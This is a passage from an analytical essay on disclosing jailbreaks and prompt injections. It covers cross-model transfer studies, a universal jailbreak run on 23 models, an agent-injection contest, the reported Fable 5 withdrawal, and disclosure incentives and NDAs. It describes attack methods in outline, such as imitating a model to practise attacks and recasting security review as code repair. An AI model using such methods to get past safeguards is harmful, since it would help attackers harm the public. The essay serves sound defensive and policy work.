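Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to explain these conflicting results. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models, and compared all 380 pairs of source and target models. They collected ten answers to each prompt from each model and rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The average rating was the prompt's strength on that model. They counted a prompt as successful on a target model if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

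To measure how alike two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each model they found the 100 prompts whose internal representations lay closest to each prompt, and recorded these as links. The similarity of the two models is then

similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in either model

A similarity score of 1 would mean that both models group the prompts identically. Attacks were more likely to transfer when they were stronger on the source model and when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so low similarity doesn't rule it out.

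This first result is only a correlation. In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues changed the similarity between models by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. For one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks built on the imitator after training worked better on the imitated model than those built before training, which is good evidence that similarity causes transfer.

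An attacker could do the same with a commercial model, asking it only harmless questions until the imitation was close enough to practise attacks on. Refusal training wouldn't prevent this, so Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers outside the model. They tested only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, without such classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a leading company's product.

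### Stronger sources, wider transfer

Attacks built automatically on small open-weight models still do poorly against the best closed ones. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which improves on the 2023 method, built a string on the smaller Vicuna that had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) had limited success transferring an image attack from a small open model to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It attributes this to the commercial models being more than ten times larger than the source. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks built on an open model with 14 billion parameters succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did much better on several other open models.

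Attacks in ordinary language seem to transfer better between models. *ICON* (2026) reports that 95.9% of the prompts that had broken a Claude 4.5 model also worked on GPT-4o and 92.3% worked on Llama 4, though only 67.9% of those that had broken GPT-4o worked on Qwen-max. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also reports high rates for conversations developed on one open model and reused unchanged on closed models. Both reports come from the attacks' inventors, who have reason to prefer favourable tests, and GPT-4o was an old model by then. But the results fit Angell's account, because a prompt that exploits how models in general interpret a situation should depend less on the details of any one model.

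The most useful evidence for a researcher comes from a contest in which 464 participants attacked AI agents with prompt injections, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). To succeed, participants usually had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning this in its final message to the user. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models in the contest and two others.

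How well an attack transferred depended on which model it had beaten. Participants found only 44 attacks in this set that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, but these worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model and one of the weakest, never worked on Opus. One participant supplied all 63 versions of a template that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

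Part of the pattern may arise because participants could try an idea on one model and adapt it for the next, so an attack credited to Opus may already have beaten several others. Forty-four attacks is also a small sample. Still, a researcher who breaks the best-defended model should assume that most others are vulnerable until she has tested them. She learns little about strong models from breaking a weak one.

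*APort Vault* (2026) found much less transfer when success meant an unauthorised payment. It replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models acting as payment agents. Only 83 worked on any model, and none worked on more than five. Attacks that merely led a model to request a payment transferred far more readily. The paper concludes that a business could probably escape a known attack by switching models, but that switching would give no general protection.

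### One jailbreak, 23 models

The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper tried to report in 2025 came out of safety research. While building monitors to catch AI agents that misbehave covertly, he had written a prompt that made models produce realistic examples of this behavior. In September he wondered whether a criminal could use the same prompt. After two or three hours of changes, it worked reliably on one model, and within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of four leading models without adjusting it for each one.

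He later ran it on 23 models from seven developers, with 179 forbidden requests about weapons and cyberattacks. He also sent each request without the jailbreak and counted only answers with a perfect score for harmful detail. The DeepSeek models and Llama 4 Maverick complied almost every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied every time, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 never did. Kimi K2.5 complied with 99.4% of requests when it answered immediately but only 23.5% when it reasoned first.

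These comparisons are fairer than most because the prompt and the requests stayed the same, but they are one person's tests, with an AI model as judge and a single run of the requests. They also can't show how each model would have done when he found the jailbreak. Grok 4 was one of the easiest to break in the autumn of 2025, and newer Grok models mostly resist the prompt, but he doesn't know whether the company acted on his report.

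He also removed the prompt's components one at a time. Removing one of them cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still complied 47% of the time. A fix aimed at that component would have worked much better for Claude than for Gemini.

Barton-Cooper published these results without the prompt. He worried that even a general description might let someone rebuild it, and that naming the weakest models would direct attackers to them. He decided to publish because he had contacted developers wherever he could find a channel, other researchers had already described every component, FAR.AI had recently published a similar amount of detail, and he thought public awareness would do some good. Developers and government institutes can ask him for a fuller private report.

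The argument that the components were already known isn't very strong by itself. His own tests suggest that developers had prepared for the separate techniques but not for the combination, so attackers were missing the combination. The better justification is that he didn't explain how to combine them. The jailbreaker known as Pliny had also independently used a similar idea against GPT-5.2, which suggests that others would have found it.

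### Refusals, answers and filters

A high transfer rate may mean just that the second model didn't refuse. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often counted harmless responses as successful jailbreaks, which greatly overstated transfer. The models may differ in ability as well as in caution. If a prompt gets an expert answer from one model and a confident but wrong answer from a second, the second model's developer has less to fix, and attackers gain less from knowing that the second model answers the prompt.

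An attack that beats one company's filters may fail against another's. In Barton-Cooper's tests, a filter in front of some Grok models seemed to block 30% to 41% of the plain requests and none of the jailbroken ones, but the model behind it usually refused the jailbroken ones. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the filters blocked 114 of the 179 attempts when the model answered at once and all 179 when it reasoned first. He inferred this from empty replies, so it is uncertain exactly how much the filters stopped and how much the models did.

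Separate filters may resemble each other less than the models do. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes altered images that made a filter flag safe pictures as unsafe. They worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the filter they were built to attack, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on others, which process images differently. This result may not apply to attacks that get past a filter, and text classifiers trained on similar examples might have more in common. AISI ran a separate search against each company's classifiers and succeeded against both, so a method can carry over even when each attack string has to be built afresh.

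A researcher should therefore test whether her finished prompt works on other companies' models, and whether her method does. If the prompt works, publishing it exposes those companies to attack immediately. If only the method works, publishing the prompt does them limited harm, but publishing the method could harm them all.

### Telling several companies at once

An attack that affects several developers is harder to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 1% chance per month of leaking a report, through a careless employee or a break-in. With one company and a three-month embargo, the chance of a leak is about 3%. With five companies it is about 14%, and if they all wait nine months because the slowest one needs that long, it rises to about 36%.

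A researcher whose attack works on several companies' models can tell all the companies on the same day and set one publication date, extending it only if a company is close to a fix. A slower company will still be exposed on that date. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much its model adds to the tools attackers already have. If a weak chatbot needs another six months to fix, that is a poor reason to delay a warning about five strong ones, though the researcher can keep the working prompt private for longer.

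When one company fixes a flaw, the fix can alert attackers to the same flaw in other companies' models. Outsiders can't inspect a hosted model, but they can notice when it starts refusing a style of request it used to answer, and they may then try that style on a rival's model. Announcing the fix makes the rival's flaw more obvious, so companies should agree on when to announce fixes as well as when to make them.

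Downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable until someone updates them, however long the embargo lasts. This matters more for prompt injection, where the victim runs the model, than for jailbreaks, because criminals can usually remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway. Publishing an injection that works on a popular open-weight model endangers every assistant built on a copy that nobody updates.

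Dziemian and colleagues took this kind of care when releasing their attacks. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full collection to AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. They published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models. This protected the closed models well but left people who had built assistants on Qwen exposed. The companies had helped to run the contest, so the organisers knew whom to contact, which independent researchers often don't.

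Legal terms can also stop a researcher from warning other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the non-disclosure agreements in the main reward programmes don't clearly allow someone to tell a second company about a jailbreak that affects both. Anthropic's programme for cyberattack jailbreaks explicitly allows it. A researcher who joins a restrictive programme may be paid to keep quiet about a flaw in another company's product, so she should first test for transfer, then either warn other developers before she signs or get written permission to warn them.

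### How transfer helps defenders

If one prompt breaks five models, examples of it can help protect all five. A company could train its classifier on a rival's examples before any attacker tried the prompt on the company's own model, much as Peng and colleagues used a few samples to block whole families of jailbreaks. Small developers would gain most, because they can't afford specialist teams to look for attacks.

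The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use it heavily and publish how much they do. Until then, a researcher can't assume that a report to one member will reach the rest. The agreement also doesn't require anyone to tell developers outside the forum, whose models may be the easiest to break.

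They propose that an independent body notify all affected companies and the relevant government agencies at the same time, under one limited embargo, and host shared examples for training classifiers. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities made a start on the reporting part by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. The tool still depends on companies choosing to respond.

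Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe how such a centre could direct reports. Each report would carry tags, and Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with one of its Llama models. The weakness is that somebody has to know which tags apply. A researcher who tested only one model would tag only that one, and the other affected developers would not be notified.

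Software security has long dealt with flaws that affect many products at once, most often in a shared library, which is code that many programs include. Log4Shell was one. The library's maintainers can write one patch for everyone, but each product's owner still has to find and install it, which may take years. A jailbreak that works on several models has no shared code to repair, so each developer has to make its own fix and check it for unwanted refusals. But a fix to a hosted model reaches all its users immediately.

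Products that use a developer's hosted model get the developer's fix without doing anything. Products built on fine-tuned copies of an open-weight model are the hardest to fix. They share the original's weakness, as users of a software library do, but they have to repeat their own fine-tuning to adopt the developer's improved version.

### Testing before deciding

A researcher can get a useful estimate of transfer in a few days:

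1. Choose current models from the main developers, at least one open-weight model, and any model closely related to the one she attacked.
2. Prepare requests that the models normally refuse but whose answers would do little damage, and decide in advance what counts as a useful answer.
3. Send each request several times without the attack, then several times with it. Repeat this on the original model on the same day.
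4. Spend a fixed time, perhaps an hour for each model, adapting the attack where it failed.
5. Record for each failure whether a filter blocked the request, the model refused it, or the answer was useless.
6. Report to every developer whose model failed, and send each only the examples that affect its own products.

Rerunning an attack on the original model is important but easy to skip. In the prompt injection contest, many successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same models. If an attack works half the time on the original model, it would still fail three times in a row on an equally vulnerable model 12.5% of the time.

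A researcher's test setup can also make her attack look much more general than it is, for example if she instructs the models to comply. At one level of the *APort Vault* tests, the payment agents had such an instruction, and 13 attacks beat 13 of the 14 models.

She should also test models with reasoning on and off, because Kimi K2.5 would have looked almost defenceless or fairly resistant depending on that setting. Developers change hosted models without notice, so a result from March may be wrong by June. She should repeat the test shortly before publication, which can also show whether any of the companies has fixed the flaw.

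Every prompt she sends to a hosted model puts a copy of the unpublished attack in another company's records, and services that pass requests on to many models may keep copies too. Sending forbidden requests to five companies also breaks each company's rules, and she could lose her accounts with all of them. She can lower both risks by starting with open-weight models on her own machine and asking the developers of closed models for permission before testing theirs, though an attack that fails on the open models may still work on the closed ones.

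## Judging whether publicity will make developers act

The formula for the extra months that attackers gain from a paper assumed that a developer takes equally long to fix a flaw whether or not anyone publishes it. Many people publish attacks because they believe that publication makes developers fix flaws sooner. They argue that when a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to cheat a pensioner, the pensioner bears the loss, while preventing it would take up the developer's engineers' time and annoy its customers with extra refusals. If nobody outside the company knows about the flaw, the company has reason to fix it slowly or leave it alone. Publicity harms the developer itself, through bad headlines, lost customers and questions from officials.

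### How long a deadline should be

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this argument. A planner acting for the public, such as CERT, chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor chooses when to release a patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more, but a slower one leaves its customers exposed for longer. Because the vendor takes only part of its customers' losses into account, it typically releases the patch later than is best for society. The planner can improve the outcome by shortening the secrecy period, and the vendor sometimes responds by releasing the patch on the day the period ends.

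A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that fixing a flaw in t days costs K ÷ t, so a fix in half the time costs twice as much. The flaw does h dollars of harm a day while it is secret, and the developer bears only a share s of that harm. If the developer expects no publicity, it minimises K ÷ t + s × h × t, which gives

t = √(K ÷ (s × h))

The best time for everyone together is √(K ÷ h). A developer that bears 4% of the harm takes five times that long, because its time is divided by the square root of its share, and the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

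Suppose a 60-day fix costs $60,000, which makes K 3.6 million. The flaw does $1,000 of harm a day while it is secret and $16,000 a day once a researcher publishes all the details. The table shows how this developer would respond to different deadlines.

| Deadline before full publication | Fix ready after | Cost of the fix | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the flaw stays secret) | 300 days | $12,000 | $300,000 | $312,000 |
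| 90 days | 90 days | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| 75 days | 75 days | $48,000 | $75,000 | $123,000 |
| 30 days | 75 days | $48,000 | $750,000 | $798,000 |
| Immediate publication | 75 days | $48,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,248,000 |

The developer meets the 90-day and 75-day deadlines because its daily share of the harm would rise sixteenfold if it missed them. With a deadline shorter than 75 days, rushing would cost the developer more than its share of the extra harm, so it misses the deadline and the flaw becomes public before it is fixed. A 30-day deadline does more damage than no deadline. In this example, the best deadline is the shortest one the developer will meet.

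Oddly, a developer that bears less of the harm needs a longer deadline. A developer that bears 1% of the harm would take 150 days to act, even after full publication. This is an uncomfortable result for jailbreaks, because most of their victims have no connection to the developer.

The calculation so far leaves out embarrassment. Suppose a publicly known flaw costs the 4% developer $800 a day in reputation until it is fixed. If a researcher immediately announces that the flaw exists but gives no details, and the harm stays at $1,000 a day, the developer finishes the fix in about 65 days. The fix and the harm together cost about $120,000, less than any total in the table. Embarrassment hurries the developer in this case, and publishing the details would only add harm. An announcement without proof may embarrass real companies less, because they can dispute it.

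A researcher won't know any of these numbers for a real company, but the model is still useful for judging a request for more time. In one extension, Arora and colleagues let the vendor choose how good to make its patch, and found that a longer period of secrecy doesn't always produce a better one.

### What disclosure did to software vendors

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), tests the idea on records of flaws from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website. Disclosure made vendors nearly 2.5 times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw. The patch would take 100 days on average, and there would be a 40% chance that the flaw was still open after 90 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, the average would fall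 to 40 days and the chance that the flaw was still open after 90 days would fall to 10%.

Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT disclosed the flaw, which suggests that they cared who was applying the pressure.

Some of the effect may come from when researchers choose to publish. A researcher who hears that a patch is nearly ready may feel free to publish, and the publication then seems to have caused the patch. The data also record only when a patch came out, which would be less informative for jailbreaks because their fixes are often partial.

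No similar figures exist for AI, because companies don't publish how long they take to fix jailbreaks. The evidence consists of individual cases, and the best documented of them is unusual.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

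Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called Trump administration officials on the Thursday night to say its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it didn't explain.

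At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a formal order imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison (2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute and stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

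Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first programme of rewards for reporting flaws. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her. By her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers had collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and written new code with deliberate ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older Anthropic model, to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it did repair the code when they asked the models to do that instead. The researchers then turned the results by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

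### Three accounts of the same jailbreak

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if governments recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release a new one. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a legal process with clear rules.

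The government gave its reasons less openly. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. A person familiar with the administration's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the administration would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

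This argument has some merit. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and an official who learns of one way around them can't know within a day whether it leads to others. That is a reason to test the model urgently, but it doesn't explain why an order about a security risk cut off allied countries' defenders as well as their enemies.

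Moussouris said the government's response didn't match what the report contained. In her view, the requests worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. People who defend software need a model to repair code, explain why the repair matters and test it, so a company can't remove those abilities without making the model worse at defence.

Later tests support the critics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that all eight of the other models tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. On these results, the jailbreak let attackers do almost nothing they couldn't already do with other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Moussouris had independently reached a similar view.

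Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway. With the government, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the export controls were lifted, as Tom's Hardware also reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

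On 26 June the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited weeks of negotiation with "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

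People sometimes cite this episode as proof that publicity works, even though Amazon hadn't published anything. It had made something close to a private report, but to officials with power over the developer, and they didn't need to see a working attack in the newspapers before they acted. The episode shows that strong pressure can make a company add a safeguard within weeks. That safeguard probably prevented very little harm, since weaker models could already do the same things.

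### An automated reply

Eight months earlier, xAI had sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report of a universal jailbreak. By ordinary standards, that jailbreak was much more serious than getting a model to repair code. xAI's reward programme for security flaws excludes problems with the model itself and directs them to the same safety address he had used. The company may have acted on the report without telling him.

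A research group's standing in the field may not be enough to make developers act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI, which tests many of their models before release, but that there is no guarantee they will act on its findings.

These two cases suggest that the influence of the people asking for a response predicts it better than the seriousness of the flaw does. A major investor with White House contacts got a model withdrawn within a day. But two cases can't establish a rule, and a company and a government may respond to different things.

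Anthropic's reporting programmes show the effect of external pressure. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a public channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks and began drafting a severity scale. But it kept the non-disclosure agreement in its programme for weapons jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that external pressure explains this difference better than the severity of the risk does.

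Anthropic could reply that the two subjects deserve different rules because a leaked weapons jailbreak might do irreversible damage. That would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not forbidding a researcher to say she found a flaw that the company has since fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave seem mostly right. The more open channel covers the subject that alarmed officials, while jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon still go through the closed channel.

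### What companies refuse to hear about

Few companies have faced pressure like that, and most show little interest in jailbreak reports in their published policies. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies in 2025 and found that only 11 mentioned jailbreaks in a policy on reporting flaws, and only three of those accepted reports of them. Companies were slightly more open to reports of harmful answers, which 10 policies accepted and 12 rejected.

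The companies' reasons vary in quality. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI said that such problems "cannot be fixed directly". Meta complained that they can't be reproduced consistently. For AI flaws of all kinds, the most common reasons were that a report showed too little impact (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven).

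Google's first reason makes sense for prompt injection and other attacks on users, where an attacker who can reach only his own account does no harm. It fails for jailbreaks, because someone can jailbreak a model in his own session and use the output to defraud or injure other people. Meta's reason is stronger, since staff will struggle to confirm a jailbreak that works one time in 50, but the person reporting it can address this by saying how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

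Companies whose policies mention AI flaws have better procedures. About 65% of these policies commit to response times, against 31% of policies that don't mention AI, and 67% promise some legal protection to researchers who follow the rules, against 18%. These promises may not cover researchers whose type of finding the policy excludes. Piao and colleagues also counted 205 changes to companies' AI-related rules between 2018 and August 2025, most of them about which systems and flaws to accept, so a researcher should read the current policy.

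A lack of good ways to report jailbreaks can also lead to the most harmful kind of publicity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who jailbreak models simply post their findings on X. When OpenAI invited people to look for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that the non-disclosure agreement would silence participants and that everyone outside the programme still had nowhere to report. Anthropic has written that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on a black market.

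### How pressure goes wrong

Publicity encourages developers to make fixes that outsiders can see. After a headline about a jailbreak, reporters and customers will paste the published prompt into the chatbot, and the developer can answer the criticism by blocking that prompt. Few people will notice whether variations still work. Anthropic's figure of over 99% refers only to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show whether variations were blocked too. That hardly mattered in this case, because the technique gave attackers so little. If a jailbreak produced weapons guidance, though, a researcher should worry that a deadline and hostile press will push the developer into adding a quick text filter and confidently announcing a fix.

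Pressure can also make a company block too much, because missing an attack now causes it more trouble than refusing a customer. Fable 5 had already launched with an unusually large safety margin. Anthropic widened that margin after the June order, and some routine coding requests now go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, as RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes. Opus 4.8 is capable enough that most programmers probably lose little. But security staff send the requests that look most like an attacker's, so the extra refusals fall most heavily on defenders.

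When the pressure comes through a government, the response may be to restrict access rather than repair the flaw. The June order left the flaw in place and removed two models from everyone, including defenders who were using them to repair software. One person told Axios that the episode amounted to a licensing system in practice, because no company would now defy the White House. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. These commitments are sensible, but they came out of a confrontation over a trivial finding. Anthropic had said openly at launch that some jailbreaks would get through, and a rival watching the episode might decide that it's safer to say less.

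In principle, liability should be better than publicity at getting developers to act, because it makes them bear more of the harm. In the simplified model above, raising the developer's share of the harm from 4% to 25% would cut the time it takes to act without any publicity from 300 days to 120. But plaintiffs alleging negligence usually want to show that the company knew about the danger. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, legal scholars warned in 2024 that this can deter developers from documenting risks, because the documents might later help plaintiffs. Having no channel for reports, and answering none, also leaves a company with fewer such documents.

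They suspect that this explains some of the silence. They have no direct evidence that any company has ignored a report for this reason, and silence from an understaffed safety team would look the same from outside. But companies do take liability seriously. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited AI companies' liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, then withdrew its support after a public backlash.

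A researcher can weaken this incentive by keeping a dated copy of her report and proof that the company received it. There is then a record even if the company keeps none, and a court may judge the company more harshly for ignoring the report than for fixing the problem slowly. How much protection she gets depends on local law, and she may have broken the company's usage policy to get the evidence.

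### Telling in advance whether a developer will respond

The easiest test is to try old jailbreaks on a company's newest model. If techniques that have been public for a year still work, general publicity hasn't led the company to block them, and another paper of the same kind probably won't either. In FAR.AI's test, for example, known techniques produced universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 but none of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A paper or news story that names the company might still prompt it to act.

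The other signs take a little more work:

| What to check | Suggests that a private report will be enough | Suggests that it won't |
|---|---|---|
| The company's policy | It accepts jailbreaks and commits to a response time | It excludes them, or offers only a general address |
| People who have reported flaws before | Engineers asked them questions, and the attack later failed | They got automated replies, or long disputes about severity |
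| Existing safeguards for this kind of harm | The company has classifiers that it can retrain | It has nothing beyond refusal training |
| Who would complain | Business customers or officials already ask about this harm | The victims are scattered and don't know which model was involved |

Existing safeguards matter because willingness to act isn't enough. A company that wants to help but has no fraud classifier has a high K in the model. It will need months to build a classifier, and publishing after 30 days would expose people without speeding up the work.

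A researcher can use these signs to estimate two rough probabilities: that the developer will fix the flaw within, say, 90 days if she tells only the company, and that it will do so if it also expects publicity. Suppose she estimates 85% and 90% for a company with a good record. Publicity adds five percentage points, which would rarely justify giving attackers any help. For a company that ignores reports but sells to banks, she might estimate 20% and 60%, and the 40-point difference could justify giving attackers considerable help. For a company that has ignored all its past bad publicity, 5% and 10% might be fair, so publicity again adds very little, even though this company most deserves it. She should lower the second figure if she expects the company to respond to pressure only by filtering out her example.

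These guesses will be unreliable at first, but she can improve them before revealing how the attack works. Her first message to the company can state the type of harm, roughly how often the attack succeeds and when she plans to discuss it publicly, and ask for a secure way to send the details. If an engineer replies within a few days and asks which variations she tried, she can raise her estimate of the chance that a private report will get the company to act. If nobody replies after a second message through another route, she can lower it.

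She may then have to look for someone with more influence, as Amazon did. Officials, large customers and government testers can press a company even if the attack isn't published, but many of them can't judge a jailbreak, and the June order shows how a frightened official may react to one. A researcher who takes that route should put a comparison with weaker models on the first page. Amazon's researchers had also tried their requests on Opus, and Anthropic and the government took two weeks to settle whether Fable 5 had done anything that other models couldn't.

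## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

By this stage a researcher has a rough idea of who could act on her finding, whether the developer can and will fix the flaw, what attackers would gain, and which other models share the weakness. She can now compare the five options in the table. She can move to a more open option later, but she can't make a published attack secret again. So if two options look about equally good, she should start with the more secret one, unless criminals are already using the attack.

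| Option | Estimates that favour it | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A fix would itself do harm, for example by helping an authoritarian government identify protesters | Evidence that others are using the attack against people who could protect themselves |
| Private report only | The developer responds well to reports and can fix the flaw completely, and no other model has it | The attack works elsewhere, the developer stops answering, or it blocks only the reported example |
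| Coordinated disclosure | The developer can fix most of the flaw before attackers are likely to find it, and other defenders would learn from the details | Signs that attackers have the technique, or a fix that fails against new variations |
| Public description without the means to repeat the attack | Nobody can fix the flaw completely, or the developer acts only under pressure, and some readers could use the warning | A capable AI assistant can rebuild the attack from the description |
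| Full disclosure | Attackers already have the technique, or it gives them nothing that free tools don't | A model on which the attack would give them something new |

Telling no one about an attack is seldom better than reporting it privately. A private report keeps the attack nearly as secret and lets someone work on a fix, even if, for an open-weight model, the fix can only go into the next release.

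Whether to report a flaw privately or through coordinated disclosure depends mostly on who else could learn from it. If a company repairs a faulty filter in a day, other defenders learn little from publication, though customers learn how the company treats reports. An attack that would also get past rivals' classifiers is worth publishing once those rivals have had time to prepare.

Full disclosure suits old, widely shared jailbreaks and few other attacks. If an attack could help someone kill many people, the researcher should not publish the working prompts even after a fix, because a variation may still work or another developer's model may still be vulnerable.

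### Which parts help whom

Revealing only that a flaw exists gives a regulator or customer all they need, but it also helps attackers slightly. Skilled attackers learn that a search can succeed, and some who would have given up on a strong model may keep trying.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a flaw exists without revealing how to exploit it. At a Paris conference in October 2026, the security company Calif demonstrated that it could jailbreak an iPhone 18 Pro, removing Apple's restrictions. According to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026), Calif published no technical details, and Apple's update of 26 October fixed most of the flaws involved. Calif may have told Apple about them well before the demonstration, so the quick fix isn't evidence that publicity led Apple to act.

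The idea behind an attack helps skilled people on both sides, so the researcher has to work out whether defenders need it. She can write her advice to defenders first, then add only the details they need to follow it. AISI, for example, could recommend monitoring traffic in batches without releasing the code or attack strings for Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

Code and other tools mainly help less skilled people, and researchers sometimes withhold the wrong part. *ADVERSA* withholds its attack prompts, but its list of released material includes the model that wrote them, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. It was fine-tuned to write attacks because ordinary models often refuse to, as GPT-4 did for about 85% of such requests in early tests. Someone who couldn't write a jailbreak could use the released model to produce new ones.

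The danger is limited. Only four of the attacker model's 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, it tended to drift from its objective in long conversations, and the experiment ran it on four expensive processors. A skilled attacker could also build something similar, since the training took about ten hours on a single processor. But the tool is probably more useful to unskilled readers than the prompts the paper held back.

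### What the reporting routes allow

A researcher who chooses coordinated disclosure may find that no available route permits it. To report a weapons jailbreak through OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programme, she must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that participants don't see the rubric the companies use to grade reports. Critics of OpenAI's programme complained that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their submission.

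Signing therefore turns coordinated disclosure into a private report, so she can't warn anyone if the company does nothing. This may be acceptable for a weapons jailbreak that affects one company with a good record, since she would have withheld the prompts anyway. Before signing, she can ask for written permission to describe the flaw in general terms after a fix or an agreed date, and to tell governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every programme to include these terms, while keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret.

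A researcher who finds a jailbreak of Fable 5 that enables cyberattacks can report it through Anthropic's open channel, but that channel doesn't pay, so she may have to choose between a reward and the freedom to discuss her finding publicly.

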